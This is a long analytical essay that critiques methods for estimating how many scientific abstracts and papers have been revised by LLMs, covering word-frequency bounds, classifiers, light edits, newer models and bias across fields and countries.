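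The 31% for 2024 is more than twice the 13.5% from the plain surplus. The collections differ, since the newer one includes only open-access papers with a standard set of sections, but the division can account for much of the gap. If 56% of abstracts would have contained one of the words anyway, dividing the 13.5-point surplus by the remaining 44% gives 31%.

For full papers, the December 2025 estimate is 89%. This is higher than for abstracts partly because a longer text gives authors more places to use an LLM. When sections are compared using random passages of about 255 words, the estimates are 68% for the discussion, 67% for the abstract and 32% for the methods. Abstracts are among the most heavily revised parts of a paper, so a study of abstracts alone would overstate how much of the whole text LLMs had revised.

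### From a bound to an estimate

Holzwarth and colleagues then treat the highest bound as an estimate of the prevalence, because q is close to 1 for the best sets. Revised texts contain marker words more often than human ones, so m must be at least as high as q and therefore also close to 1.

That is true, but it isn't enough. The denominator is m − h, and if h is also high, a small error in m makes a large difference. Their data for full papers from 2025 show this. With a fixed set of 251 words, 95% of the papers contained at least one, and the resulting estimate was 68%, which implies an expected share of about 84%. Other plausible values give quite different results:

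| Expected without LLMs (h) | Revised papers with a marker word (m) | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 100% | 68% |
| 84% | 98% | 78% |
| 84% | 95% | 100% |
| 86% | 100% | 63% |
| 89% | 100% | 53% |

In the second and third rows, the estimate is below the true figure, as a lower bound should be, but these rows show that it need not be close. The last two rows are more worrying because the "lower bound" is above the true figure. If human writing had drifted so that 89% of papers would now contain a marker word even without LLMs, the method would give 68% when the true figure was 53%.

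Holzwarth and colleagues also ran a simulation, in which the estimate was within two points of the truth at every prevalence from 0% to 100%. They generated 100,000 texts a year and 500 marker words, each 1.5 to 6 times as likely in an LLM text as in a human one. The settings make the task easy in three ways:

- **Strong revision.** Every LLM text gets the full increase in every word, so there are no light edits.
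- **Independent words.** A text that lacks one marker word is no more likely to lack the others. In real abstracts, an author who removes "crucial" probably also removes "pivotal".
- **No drift.** The method is given the true human frequencies, so it doesn't have to project anything.

The first setting is quite extreme. An average human text in the simulation contains 20 of the 500 marker words, and an average LLM text contains roughly 75. In a real abstract of median length, 75 different marker words would make up almost a third of the text.

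The bound gets closer to the true prevalence as LLMs add more marker words. If marker words were rare and independent, and an LLM added an average of k words from the chosen set to each abstract it revised, the share of those abstracts with no marker word would shrink by a factor of e^(−k). The bound would then recover a fraction 1 − e^(−k) of the true prevalence, which is 98% for four added words, 86% for two and 63% for one. A thorough rewrite could easily add four, but a light edit might add one or none, and the method would then miss a large part of LLM use.

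The simulation confirms the algebra, but it can't show that real abstracts meet the conditions. A harder test would have LLMs revise a known share of abstracts from 2022, some of them lightly, and check whether the method recovers that share. A second test would fit the trend to 2013–2017 and estimate the prevalence in 2020, which should be zero. The result would show how much ordinary drift adds to the estimate, including any increase from choosing the highest of several bounds.

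Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends entirely on the projection, which becomes less reliable each year. They cite surveys as support, chiefly Wiley's figure of over 70%, but that figure may well come from a group that already used AI. The 68% estimate for December 2025 is probably too low if human vocabulary has changed little, and possibly too high if it has changed a lot. The published standard error of two percentage points doesn't account for either possibility.

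### Compared with classifiers

Counting words takes much less computation than running a classifier, though the saving hardly matters for abstracts. Once the frequencies are known, Liang's mixture estimate needs about 70 arithmetic operations for a sentence of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), while a classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, needs 2.7 billion. But a million abstracts contain perhaps ten million sentences, which a modern graphics processor can run through BERT in well under an hour. The saving matters more with full texts, or when the alternative is a commercial detector that charges by the word.

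Liang also found the mixture estimate more accurate on peer reviews, with errors below 2.4 percentage points. One ready-made detector flagged about 99% of sentences and another almost none, whatever the true share. The BERT classifier did better but still flagged only 18.8% of sentences at one conference and 13.8% at another when the true share was 25%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to BERT, because its figures are the raw shares of flagged text, not corrected for recall and false positives. The first conference implies a recall of about 72%. Applying that recall to the second conference raises its estimate from 13.8% to about 18%, still well short of 25%, because recall there was only about 52%. BERT also had to classify single sentences, which is much harder than classifying whole abstracts.

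Kobak and colleagues object that detectors are black boxes whose results nobody can examine word by word. With the excess-vocabulary method, a reader can look up "potential" in PubMed and check how much more often it appears than expected. This is an advantage over neural networks, but a smaller one over classifiers that give each word a visible weight, such as the one Askitas trained on economics abstracts.

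Excess vocabulary is the only one of these methods that requires no machine-written text, so it makes no assumptions about prompts or models. But it relies more heavily on the projection, because it uses only the rise in selected words and counts any rise with another cause as LLM use. A classifier or a mixture estimate compares two known kinds of text and can use thousands of words, including those that LLMs avoid.

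Classifiers are clearly better for studying individual papers. An excess of "crucial" is a property of the whole collection and does not make any single abstract containing the word suspect. Some questions, such as the one Kusumegi and colleagues asked about authors' output, require a label for each paper.

They obtained their labels by applying a mixture estimate to each abstract, treating its sentences as the collection. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, do the same, and cite the error of under 3.5 points from earlier tests. But those tests used 30,000 sentences at a time, and an abstract has perhaps ten, so a single extra "crucial" can change the result considerably. Zheng and colleagues also compared their scores with those of online detectors on more than 5,000 abstracts. This check is more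 relevant, but two methods can agree about a given paper and both be wrong. Averaged over many papers, such scores can still reveal differences between groups of authors.

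## Light edits, newer models and changing human vocabulary

Researchers test most classifiers on older abstracts and GPT-3.5 revisions, but recent abstracts differ from these. Some authors have a language model make only light edits, nearly all who use one now use a newer model than GPT-3.5, and people's own vocabulary has changed since 2022. Light edits and newer models mostly lower recall, which makes the estimated share too low. Changes in human vocabulary can make it too high or too low.

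### Detectors and light polishing

In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) tested how twelve detectors respond to different amounts of polishing. They took 300 human texts from before chatbots were common, 50 from each of six kinds of writing, including paper abstracts. They then had five language models polish each text in eleven ways. Four prompts asked for a degree of change, from "extremely minor" to "major", and the other seven asked the model to change a given percentage of the words, from 1% to 75%. They dropped polished texts whose meaning had strayed too far from the original, which left 14,713.

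Many of the detectors flagged even very lightly polished text. GLTR, which checks how predictable each word is, flagged 7% of the untouched texts and 41% of those that GPT-4o had polished to an extremely minor degree. Saha and Feizi call such flags false positives because they worry about unfair accusations of plagiarism over a few small corrections. In a count of LLM-revised abstracts, however, these flags are correct, and the errors are the polished texts that detectors miss. Recall was poor for paper abstracts with extremely minor polishing, with an average detection rate between 16% and 31%, the lowest of the six kinds of writing.

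Heavy polishing was hardly easier to detect than light polishing. The detector RoBERTa-large flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. When GPT-4o and two other large models polished paper abstracts, the rate fell as the polishing got heavier, though 50 abstracts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found a similar insensitivity in Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a text is to two language models. They ran it on 1,000 arXiv abstracts from each year between 2018 and 2025, and on GPT-4o mini's revisions of them. The revisions scored about the same as the originals. The average score of the originals did not change over the years, so anyone relying on Binoculars would have concluded that ChatGPT had no effect on arXiv.

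Most of these detectors are designed to identify text that a model wrote from scratch. Classifiers trained on pairs of human and revised abstracts should be better at detecting revisions, but their training data contain few light edits. Even with Cong and Zhu's grammar prompt, the model removed almost a quarter of the words.

### Recall by amount of editing

Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, trained a detector to estimate how much a model has changed a text. Some of them work for the detection company Pangram. They had three LLMs edit human-written reviews, stories, news and educational web articles, using a list of 303 instructions. They measured the amount of editing as the distance between a sentence encoder's outputs for the original and edited texts. They then fine-tuned a language model to predict this distance from the edited text alone, since in practice only the author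 has the original draft.

Thai and colleagues treated the smallest edits as undetectable and labelled a text human if the distance was below 0.03, a limit they chose by inspecting examples. This is sensible, but it means that prevalence estimates made with EditLens leave out abstracts with only trivial corrections.

On Saha and Feizi's polished texts, the EditLens score rose with the amount of change, and its correlation with edit distance was 0.80. Pangram's detector at the time gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1. Its best cut-off for separating human text from text with any AI involvement was 0.001, and it was still right only 81% of the time, compared with 94% for EditLens. A study that used Pangram with the usual cut-off of 0.5 would have missed many edited texts.

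*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* independently tests EditLens on 273,420 edited texts, including arXiv abstracts. The table shows results for a smaller version of the detector, at a cut-off with a false positive rate of roughly 5%.

| Share of words changed | Edited texts | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 6,416 | 46.8% |
| 20–40% | 25,789 | 88.0% |
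| 40–60% | 96,223 | 96.1% |
| 60–80% | 141,718 | 98.9% |
| Over 80% | 3,274 | 97.5% |

The detector's recall is high and fairly steady when the model changes at least a fifth of the words, but it misses more than half of the texts with lighter edits. Suppose LLMs revised 30% of a collection, half of it lightly (up to 20% of the words) and half more thoroughly (40–60%). Recall across both groups would be about 71%. An analyst who assumed the 96% recall for thorough revisions would estimate a prevalence of 22%.

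Very light edits may be uncommon, because models tend to change more than they are asked to. The researchers requested changes of 30%, 50% or 70% equally often, yet 88% of the edits changed more than 40% of the words. But real authors can accept a few suggestions and ignore the rest. Grammar correction is the hardest kind of edit to detect. When the researchers used EditLens to sort texts into human, edited and generated, it classified 42% of grammar-corrected texts as human, compared with 3% to 5% for every other type of edit.

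The program in *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model edited each word and how large the change was. As the polishing requested in Saha and Feizi's data got heavier, the estimated share of edited words grew, but the average size of a change stayed about the same. A light edit is therefore much like a heavy edit to a small part of the text, so a classifier that judges the whole abstract has only a few altered phrases as evidence.

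They also checked whether the program mistakes ordinary human revision for AI editing. On a scale from 0 to 1, 86 argumentative essays scored 0.011 on average both as first drafts and as human-edited second drafts, while AI-edited versions scored 0.59. Careful rewriting by an author or a colleague should therefore add few false positives, at least with a detector trained on edited text.

### Polishing or generation?

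One way to tell generated text from polished text is to search for passages that differ in style from the text around them. DeHaan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Editors, Not Authors*, trained a word-based classifier on GPT-3.5's writing and applied it to 2,408 arXiv papers. They then used an algorithm to find where a sequence changes abruptly. If an author had pasted a generated literature review into an otherwise AI-free paper, the machine style should jump where the review starts and drop where it ends.

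DeHaan and colleagues found the machine style spread evenly through the papers. This is evidence against authors pasting in passages, but the paper's title claims more than the method can establish. An author who had an LLM write the entire paper would also produce an even style, and DeHaan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from editing. The result is also somewhat at odds with the estimates by Holzwarth and colleagues for biomedical papers, which were about twice as high for the discussion as for the methods section.

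Detectors trained on both edited and generated text can partly tell them apart. EditLens sorted texts into human, edited and generated with 90% accuracy on its makers' own test data, compared with 75% for GPTZero and 73% for Pangram. In the outside test, which included only edited texts, it classified 68% correctly and misclassified 27% as generated. That error rate rose to 39% for texts in which a language model had changed 60–80% of the words.

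The errors also depended on which model did the editing. EditLens classified 40% of the texts edited by Meta's Llama as generated, but only 12% of those edited by OpenAI's GPT-oss. If authors switched from Llama to GPT-oss, a study could report a large fall in generated abstracts even if they kept using AI for the same kind of editing.

The researchers' own logistic regression on 14 measures of style did better on this task, ranking edited and generated texts in the right order 98% of the time, compared with 85% for EditLens. The researchers explain that generated text has a more varied vocabulary and spreads its words more evenly than human text, while editing increases variety only slightly and makes the spread a little less even. But this pattern is an average over five kinds of writing. In arXiv abstracts, editing increased both variety and evenness, as generation does. The researchers'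 example prompt for generating an arXiv abstract also appears to include an existing abstract for the model to rephrase, which is closer to revision. The 98% figure may therefore be a poor guide to performance on abstracts.

*Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the structure of the argument instead. Its program splits a text into clauses and labels how they relate, for example as cause, contrast or elaboration. An LLM that polishes a draft changes the wording but largely keeps the author's order of ideas, so the structure should still look human. In the paper's data, which include arXiv texts, the mix of relations in polished texts was on average 0.92 similar to that in the human originals, compared with 0.84 for generated texts.

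Their detector also uses wording, and sorts texts into four classes: human, polished, generated, and generated but then edited. At a false positive rate of 1% for each class, it recognised on average about 83% of the texts in a class. This figure is probably too high, because versions of the same text could end up in both the training and test data.

These methods can often distinguish lightly polished abstracts from fully generated ones, but a thoroughly rewritten abstract may look like either. None has been properly tested on abstracts whose authors recorded what they asked the model to do. Until someone runs such a test, separate estimates for polished and generated abstracts deserve much less trust than the combined total.

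### Models after GPT-3.5

Most of the classifiers and mixture estimates described so far rely on GPT-3.5's style. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) used eleven models, from GPT-3.5 to several released in late 2025, to revise 2,000 arXiv abstracts from 2022. They compared the models' word choices with those in real arXiv papers up to early 2026. They used each word's trend from 2015 to 2021 to predict how common it would otherwise be.

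| Word | Use by language models | Frequency on arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| "delve", "intricate" | Newer models have dropped them | Rose, then fell |
| "furthermore" | Common in revisions by every model except GPT-5 nano | Rose sharply, then returned close to the trend |
| "together" | Older and newer models differ | Fell markedly, then rose fast |
| "the", "of" | Most models use them less than people do | Falling |
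| "via", "beyond" (in titles) | Common in titles by newer models such as DeepSeek and GPT-5 | Clearly above the trend from 2025 |

A change of model can hide LLM use. Older models apparently made the word "together" less common, and newer ones made it more common again. At some point during the rise, its frequency matched the pre-LLM trend, and an analyst who looked only at this word would have concluded that nobody was using an LLM. A method based on thousands of words is less vulnerable, but it has the same problem if many of those words change direction.

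Geng and colleagues also estimated a separate share for each model and found that the share of text in GPT-3.5's style rose and then fell. The shares for single models are rough because the estimates assume that real abstracts are a blend of human text and these models' outputs under two prompts. But the fall is what one would expect as authors moved to newer models, and someone using a GPT-3.5 classifier could easily mistake it for a decline in LLM use.

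Geng and colleagues trained classifiers to sort abstracts into seven groups: human, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude. The best one identified 87% of GPT-3.5's revisions, 81% of GPT-4o mini's and 76% of GPT-5 nano's, so old and new models from the same company leave different traces. Models from different companies, however, seem to be growing more alike. Classifiers that had to choose among four companies were right 69–79% of the time for older models and 57–66% for the newest. A classifier trained on one current model may therefore work tolerably on text revised by its competitors.

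The classifiers in the seven-way test wrongly assigned 16% to 31% of the real abstracts to a language model. Cong and Zhu's seven-way classifiers also wrongly flagged more human abstracts than their two-way ones, so adding every new model as another class could raise the false positive rate considerably. Putting all the models' revisions into a single "revised" class should avoid part of this problem.

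These experiments don't directly answer the most useful question, which is how many revisions by GPT-5 a classifier trained only on GPT-3.5 would miss. The indirect evidence mostly suggests lower recall:

- **Older polishers are easier to detect.** With extremely minor polishing, the detectors in Saha and Feizi's study flagged 45% of the texts from Llama-2, a 2023 model, and 25–32% of those from newer models. But Llama-2 probably also made heavier edits. Saha and Feizi had to discard almost 40% of its output for straying from the original, compared with 2% of GPT-4o's.
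- **Unfamiliar models reduce accuracy.** When Thai and colleagues tested EditLens on a Llama model that they had kept out of training, its average F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.85.
- **Newer models stay closer to the original wording.** Geng and colleagues found this for both of their prompts, and newer models' revisions may therefore pose some of the same problems as light edits.
- **Length can change in the opposite direction.** GPT-3.5 shortened Cong and Zhu's abstracts, whereas the newer models in the large editing study made arXiv abstracts longer on average. A classifier that had learned to associate revision with brevity would do worse on these.

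However, the mixture method that Liang trained on GPT-3.5 overestimated the share when GPT-4 wrote the text, because GPT-4 used the same typical words even more. The method may therefore have overestimated the share in 2023 and underestimated it later, once newer models had dropped words like "delve". If so, a classifier trained on GPT-3.5 would exaggerate the early growth and then show a plateau or decline that did not happen.

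Researchers could address this by retraining the estimator on abstracts revised by the models that authors were using at the time. They would still have to guess each model's market share, but even an outdated guess would be better than assuming that GPT-3.5 made all the revisions in 2026.

### Why "delve" fell and "significant" kept rising

Authors can also change how they edit a model's output. Geng and Trotta counted words in the abstracts of all 1.29 million papers posted to arXiv from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and several similar words became less common from April 2024. Researchers had published lists of words typical of ChatGPT in March and April, and Geng and Trotta think authors noticed and began to remove those words.

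"Significant" and "additionally" kept rising, although Geng and Trotta had also listed both as ChatGPT words in April. They suggest that these words are too common to arouse suspicion and that their own list attracted less attention, with 11 citations by January 2025 compared with 87 and 58 for the two papers whose listed words declined. The first reason seems stronger because "is" and "are" kept falling throughout, and few authors would think of putting back a missing "is" to hide their use of ChatGPT.

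Another group of researchers attributed the fall of "delve" to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have caused a later drop. Their argument is good on when the decline began but weaker on why it continued. Newer models have largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate", so even authors who never heard of the lists would have stopped posting abstracts with these words. The decline probably began because of the publicity and continued because of the newer models.

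If authors delete "delve" but keep the rest of the revision, an estimate based on a few famous words will be too low. A classifier that uses the whole vocabulary should lose only a little recall. Authors can also tell the model to avoid certain words. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", these words became rarer in its revisions but did not vanish. Some people deliberately disguise machine-written text, which lowers recall by an unknown amount. Geng and Trotta recommend tracking common words, including those that LLMs use less than people do.

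### People who write like ChatGPT

Researchers who read hundreds of LLM-revised abstracts may start to use words common in them, such as "underscore", even when they write without an LLM. A classifier trained on abstracts from 2021 would then be more likely to flag their work, which would raise the false positive rate and make the estimated share of LLM-revised abstracts too high.

In September 2026, TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* covered a study of 18,989 abstracts from 2019 to 2026. After late 2022, AI-associated words rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 words in computational linguistics and from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience. The rise in mathematics, from 0.9 to 1.3, may be due to chance. "Delve" appeared in 2.75% of the abstracts from 2024 but in 0.12% of those from 2026, for which the data are incomplete.

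The study's author, the computational linguist Fırat Mıhcı, argues that machine wording enters the record as human writing once an editor approves it and a person signs it. Detectors trained on older text will then wrongly flag people who have adopted the wording, while those trained on newer papers will classify it as human. Mıhcı founded HumanizeMy.ai, which presumably benefits when people distrust detectors.

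The argument is plausible, but the counts are weak evidence for it, because the words would have become more common in the same way if LLMs had revised many abstracts and people had not changed their own writing habits. The flat line in mathematics suggests that the words have not spread through all academic English, but we can infer little from it about computational linguists, who presumably read far more LLM-revised text than mathematicians do.

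### No verified human text after 2022

Researchers could measure how much LLM vocabulary people have absorbed by running a classifier on a large set of recent abstracts that nobody had revised with an LLM. They have no such set, because they must rely on authors to say whether they used an LLM, and few do. The false positive rate in the correction formula therefore always comes from old text, and nobody can check whether it still holds for recent abstracts.

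An unnoticed rise in the false positive rate distorts the estimate more when the classifier flags a smaller share of abstracts. Suppose a classifier with a recall of 90% had a false positive rate of 2% before ChatGPT, and the rate has since risen to 5%. If it flags 40% of recent computer science abstracts, an analyst who still assumes the 2% rate estimates a prevalence of 43%, while the true figure is 41%. If it flags 6% of mathematics abstracts, the same analyst estimates 4.5%, while the true figure is 1.2%.

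The spread of LLM vocabulary into human writing is also unlikely to explain a large increase on its own. If the same classifier flagged 30% of computer science abstracts in 2024 and 40% in 2026 with no growth in LLM use, its false positive rate would have had to rise from 2% to about 17% in two years, which would be a remarkably fast change in human vocabulary.

Word-frequency projections have the same gap. Geng and colleagues checked their trend lines on January to October 2022, the last months before ChatGPT, and the predictions were reasonably close. That check covers less than a year beyond the data they used to fit the lines, but their estimates for early 2026 project more than four years beyond it.

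Training on newer text would not solve the problem. If researchers labelled abstracts from 2025 as human, many of the examples would contain machine wording, and the classifier would learn to treat that wording as human. Recall would fall, and the estimated share would be too low. Training on older text risks an estimate that is too high, and this risk grows each year as human writing changes.

A better check would be to have scientists write abstracts of their current work under supervision, without a chatbot, and run the classifier on them. Even 500 such abstracts would be enough to estimate a false positive rate near 5% to within about two percentage points.

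## Accuracy across fields and languages

Researchers also use these classifiers to compare LLM use between groups, such as economists and mathematicians, or authors in China and authors in the United States. If a classifier flags a larger share of one group's abstracts, that group may use LLMs more, or its unaided writing may look more like LLM output.

### Equal use, unequal errors

Suppose LLMs revised 20% of the abstracts in each of two groups, A and B, and a classifier detects 95% of the revised abstracts in both. Its false positive rate is 2% for group A and 6% for group B.

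| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 20% | 20% |
| Flagged share | 20.6% | 23.8% |
| Flagged share minus the group's own false positive rate | 18.6% | 17.8% |
| Flagged share minus the average rate of 4% | 16.6% | 19.8% |
| Full correction with the group's own rates | 20% | 20% |

Group B has the higher flagged share, which suggests that it uses LLMs more. Subtracting each group's own false positive rate makes group A appear to use them more. Only the 80% of abstracts that are unrevised can cause false alarms, but the subtraction applies the rate to every abstract, so it removes 0.4 points too many from group A and 1.2 from group B. Subtracting one average rate from both groups leaves the false gap unchanged. Only the full formula, with separate rates for each group, gives the right answer.

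Differences in recall cause errors that can't be detected by testing the classifier on abstracts from before ChatGPT. Suppose LLMs revised 20% of the abstracts in each of two groups, and the false positive rate is 2% in both. If recall were 95% in group A and 75% in group B, the classifier would flag 20.6% of abstracts in group A and 16.6% in group B. An analyst who assumed 95% recall for both would estimate that 20% and 15.7% were revised. Recall could easily differ like this if one group mostly asks LLMs for light edits and the other has them translate whole drafts.

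### Fields with few papers

Cong and Zhu report higher error rates in fields with small training sets, such as economics and finance, but they publish only pooled results. Physics and computer science supplied about 70% of their papers from 2021, while economics and finance together supplied 1.2%. If the economics and finance classifiers had been right only 80% of the time, pooled accuracy would have fallen by about 0.2 points, too little to stand out in the pooled results.

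The held-out months contain about 17% of the year's papers. If finance had its usual share of them, its classifier was tested on only about 160 human abstracts. Eight false alarms among 160 would give a rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 2.5% and 10%.

Larger errors could change the ranking of fields. Cong and Zhu estimated 18% for finance and 22% for computer science at the end of 2023, but they left out the division in the correction formula. If the finance classifier had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 8%, including the division would raise the finance estimate to 22%. With the pooled error rates, the computer science estimate would rise only to 22.6%. The four-point gap between the fields could therefore come almost entirely from a weaker classifier for finance.

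The detector maker unslop reports false positive rates by field, ranging from 0% in mathematics, astrophysics and condensed matter to 2.5% in economics and finance and 3.5% in quantitative biology. Each rate is an average over three sensitivity settings, measured on only 200 old papers. The ten rates average 1.15%, nearly three times the 0.4% at the threshold used for the main results, so the field rates at that threshold are presumably lower. In quantitative biology, where the detector flagged 56% of recent papers, even a 3.5% false positive rate would change the estimate little.

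### Mathematics

The same detector flagged 0.7% of mathematics papers from the 12 months to July 2026, or about two papers out of 300. In November 2026, *Quanta Magazine* reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions.

Part of the discrepancy is timing. Most of the detector's 12 months came before disclosure took off in the spring and summer of 2026.

The two figures also measure different things. A mathematician who has a model find a key lemma but writes the paper unaided should disclose this, and a count of disclosures would then include the paper, though a detector would find nothing in the text. If another mathematician proves everything alone but has a chatbot rewrite the introduction without disclosing it, a detector might flag the paper, but the count would miss it. Most of the AI use disclosed in De Bie's sample was for the mathematics.

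A fair comparison would use only disclosures that AI helped with the writing, but these are hard to separate from other disclosures. De Bie points out that authors who thank a model for "proofreading" may mean that it checked the proofs or the English. Abrishami found that 6% of preprints in August credited AI with a substantial research contribution and another 19% with a smaller one, which could include help with the text.

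Counts of disclosures also miss some AI use. In Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* (2026), a mathematician describes colleagues who use AI daily but hesitate to admit it in a paper because others might judge them. De Bie wrote to the authors, for all 152 papers in the sample, to ask for a disclosure statement, and several promised to add one in their first revision. A count of the latest versions would therefore include more disclosures than a count of the first versions.

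Even allowing for all this, 0.7% looks too low. If LLMs had written much of the prose in 30 of the 300 mathematics papers (10%), a detector with the 85% recall that unslop reports for academic text would have flagged about 25 of them. To flag only two, it would have had to miss more than 90% of those 30 papers.

As unslop acknowledges, its detector may miss machine-written text in mathematics papers. The detector runs on the body of a paper after software has removed the equations and references. In mathematics, this leaves scattered fragments of theorems and proofs, which are unlike the scientific prose in the training data.

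Other estimates suggest that the detector does miss a lot of LLM use in such fields. Using word frequencies, Liang and colleagues estimated LLM modification of up to 9% in mathematics papers by September 2024, and use has hardly fallen since. In astrophysics, the detector flagged 10.7% of papers, while Saad and Ting found traces of LLM assistance in more than half of recent astronomy papers. Saad and Ting's word counts pick up lighter editing, so both results can be right about what they measure, but the detector's figure is clearly a poor estimate of how many astronomers use LLMs for writing.

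Still, mathematicians probably adopted LLMs for writing more slowly. Mathematics also came last in Cong and Zhu's results, at 3.5% compared with 10% in physics. A lack of suitable training data can't explain this, because they trained a separate classifier on mathematics abstracts, which are mostly ordinary prose, and had 36,280 mathematics papers from 2021 alone.

In most other fields, apparent LLM use far exceeds disclosed use, and disclosures may be incomplete. Drawing on experience as a journal editor, the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) writes in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* that authors who declare LLM use understate its extent.

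### Do detectors flag non-native English more often?

The best-known evidence of bias comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), in which Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. This is probably because the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people with a limited vocabulary write more predictably.

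Preprint abstracts differ from exam essays because their authors have time to revise them, often with help from co-authors, and their technical vocabulary is less predictable. Bao and colleagues tested detectors on human-written abstracts from before ChatGPT, half of them from countries where OpenAI now blocks ChatGPT. English isn't the main language in any of these countries, and most of their abstracts came from China. Even if all of GPTZero's false positives had come from the blocked countries, its false positive rate there would have been only 3.3% for biomedical abstracts and 1.7% for arXiv abstracts.

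Bao and colleagues also ran their own classifier on all the preprints in their data from before ChatGPT:

| Archive | Flagged, countries without legal access | Flagged, countries with legal access |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2.77% | 4.45% |
| bioRxiv and medRxiv | 2.35% | 2.01% |

On arXiv, the classifier made more mistakes on abstracts by authors in countries with access to ChatGPT, including all the mainly English-speaking ones. This is the opposite of the result for essays, probably because a classifier trained on pairs of abstracts relies on ChatGPT's vocabulary, much of which is fairly advanced. Holzwarth and colleagues found at least one of 251 marker words in 92% of biomedical papers from mainly English-speaking countries in 2022, compared with 79% from other countries. The share was 93% in the United States, 68% in Japan and 64% in Turkey.

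The direction of a detector's bias depends on its method. A detector that looks for predictable wording tends to penalise people with a small English vocabulary, while one that looks for words like "invaluable" tends to penalise people with a large one.

There is much less evidence on current commercial detectors. Pangram reported that version 3.3 improved on non-native English, which suggests that the previous version still wrongly flagged some of it. A detector with a low overall false positive rate can still have a much higher rate for a small group, because that group has little effect on the total. Researchers can check any detector for this by running it on preprints from before ChatGPT and reporting the false positive rate for each country.

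### China in 2023

In August 2023, Bao and colleagues' classifier flagged about 22.3% of preprints from China and 11.1% from countries with legal access to ChatGPT. Correcting these shares with the false positive rates above and the recall from the synthetic tests widens the gap:

| Error rates used | China | Countries with access |
|---|---|---|
| None (flagged share) | 22.3% | 11.1% |
| arXiv | 21.7% | 7.5% |
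| bioRxiv and medRxiv | 21.2% | 9.6% |

False positives can't plausibly explain the difference. If true use in China had been only 7.5%, the classifier's false positive rate for Chinese authors would have had to rise to about 17%, six times its earlier rate, within nine months of ChatGPT's release.

Lower recall in the other countries is harder to rule out. A Chinese author who has ChatGPT translate a draft will post an abstract full of its vocabulary, while a British author may accept only a few suggestions. But equal use would produce this gap only if the classifier caught just 35% or so of the revised abstracts from countries with access, and its result on papers that declared AI use makes such low recall unlikely. Some of the gap is probably due to heavier use among Chinese authors, and most of it to a larger number of users.

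Different false positive rates affect the smaller comparisons. Between ChatGPT's release and early February 2023, the share of arXiv preprints that the classifier flagged was 2.1 percentage points lower in countries without access to ChatGPT than in countries with access, after adjusting for subject. But the share was already 1.7 points lower before ChatGPT's release, so this is little evidence that use was lower in those countries. Over the whole period to March 2024, the share was 2.2 points higher in countries without access, and the real gap may be closer to four points once the earlier difference is corrected for. In the biomedical archives the gap was 7.9 points, and the same correction would hardly change it.

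These comparisons can't separate the effects of language and legal access, because English isn't the main language in any of the blocked countries. Bao and colleagues therefore compared Asian countries where English isn't an official or teaching language. The rate was still 2.2 points higher in those without access than in those with it. Language alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but this doesn't show that blocking ChatGPT encourages people to use it, because China may differ from South Korea and Japan in many other ways, such as the pressure to publish in English.

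### English-speaking and other countries in 2025

Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that authors used LLMs in 37% of biomedical papers from mainly English-speaking countries in 2025 and 72% of papers from elsewhere. These are full papers, and only 1.8% of the collection are preprints. They assign each paper to the country of its first author's first affiliation.

| Country | Papers with a marker word, 2022 | Estimated LLM use, 2025 (standard error) |
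|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 72% | 85% (2) |
| China | 75% | 82% (2) |
| Iran | 68% | 78% (3) |
| Japan | 68% | 55% (4) |
| Germany | 90% | 53% (4) |
| United States | 93% | 39% (5) |
| France | 88% | 33% (11) |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 28% (7) |

The estimate depends on how far the share of papers containing marker words rose above the earlier trend, and in English-speaking countries that share was already close to 100%. The published figures imply that about 94% of papers from these countries would have contained a marker word in 2025 without LLMs, and 96% did. Elsewhere, the expected share was about 82% and the actual share 95%. The 37% estimate for English-speaking countries therefore depends on a rise of roughly two percentage points, and a small error in the trend would change it a great deal. If 95% of their papers would have contained a marker word anyway, the estimate would fall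 to about 20%.

The method also assumes that every LLM-assisted paper contains at least one marker word. If a few don't, the estimates rise, and they rise much faster for the English-speaking countries:

| LLM-assisted papers with a marker word | English-speaking countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37% | 72% |
| 98% | 54% | 81% |
| 97% | 70% | 87% |

These figures are approximate because they come from rounded shares, but they show the gap could be 35 points or 17. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that the country figures may be too low because they used the same set of words for every country.

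The same problem exaggerates another of their findings, that countries where marker words were rare in 2022 now use LLMs more. Suppose authors everywhere used LLMs in 70% of their papers, and 98% of those papers contained a marker word. The method would estimate 65% for a country where 70% of papers would have contained a marker word without LLMs, but only 47% for a country where 94% would have. Some negative correlation between earlier marker word use and estimated LLM use would therefore appear even if actual LLM use were the same everywhere.

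Comparisons between countries with similar vocabulary in 2022 are more reliable. Marker words were about equally common in Japanese and South Korean papers that year, but by 2025 they appeared in 86% of Japanese papers and 96% of South Korean ones. South Korean researchers almost certainly use LLMs more, though English is a foreign language in both countries. The estimate for France is also well below the one for Germany, but the standard error for France is so large that the difference could be due to chance.

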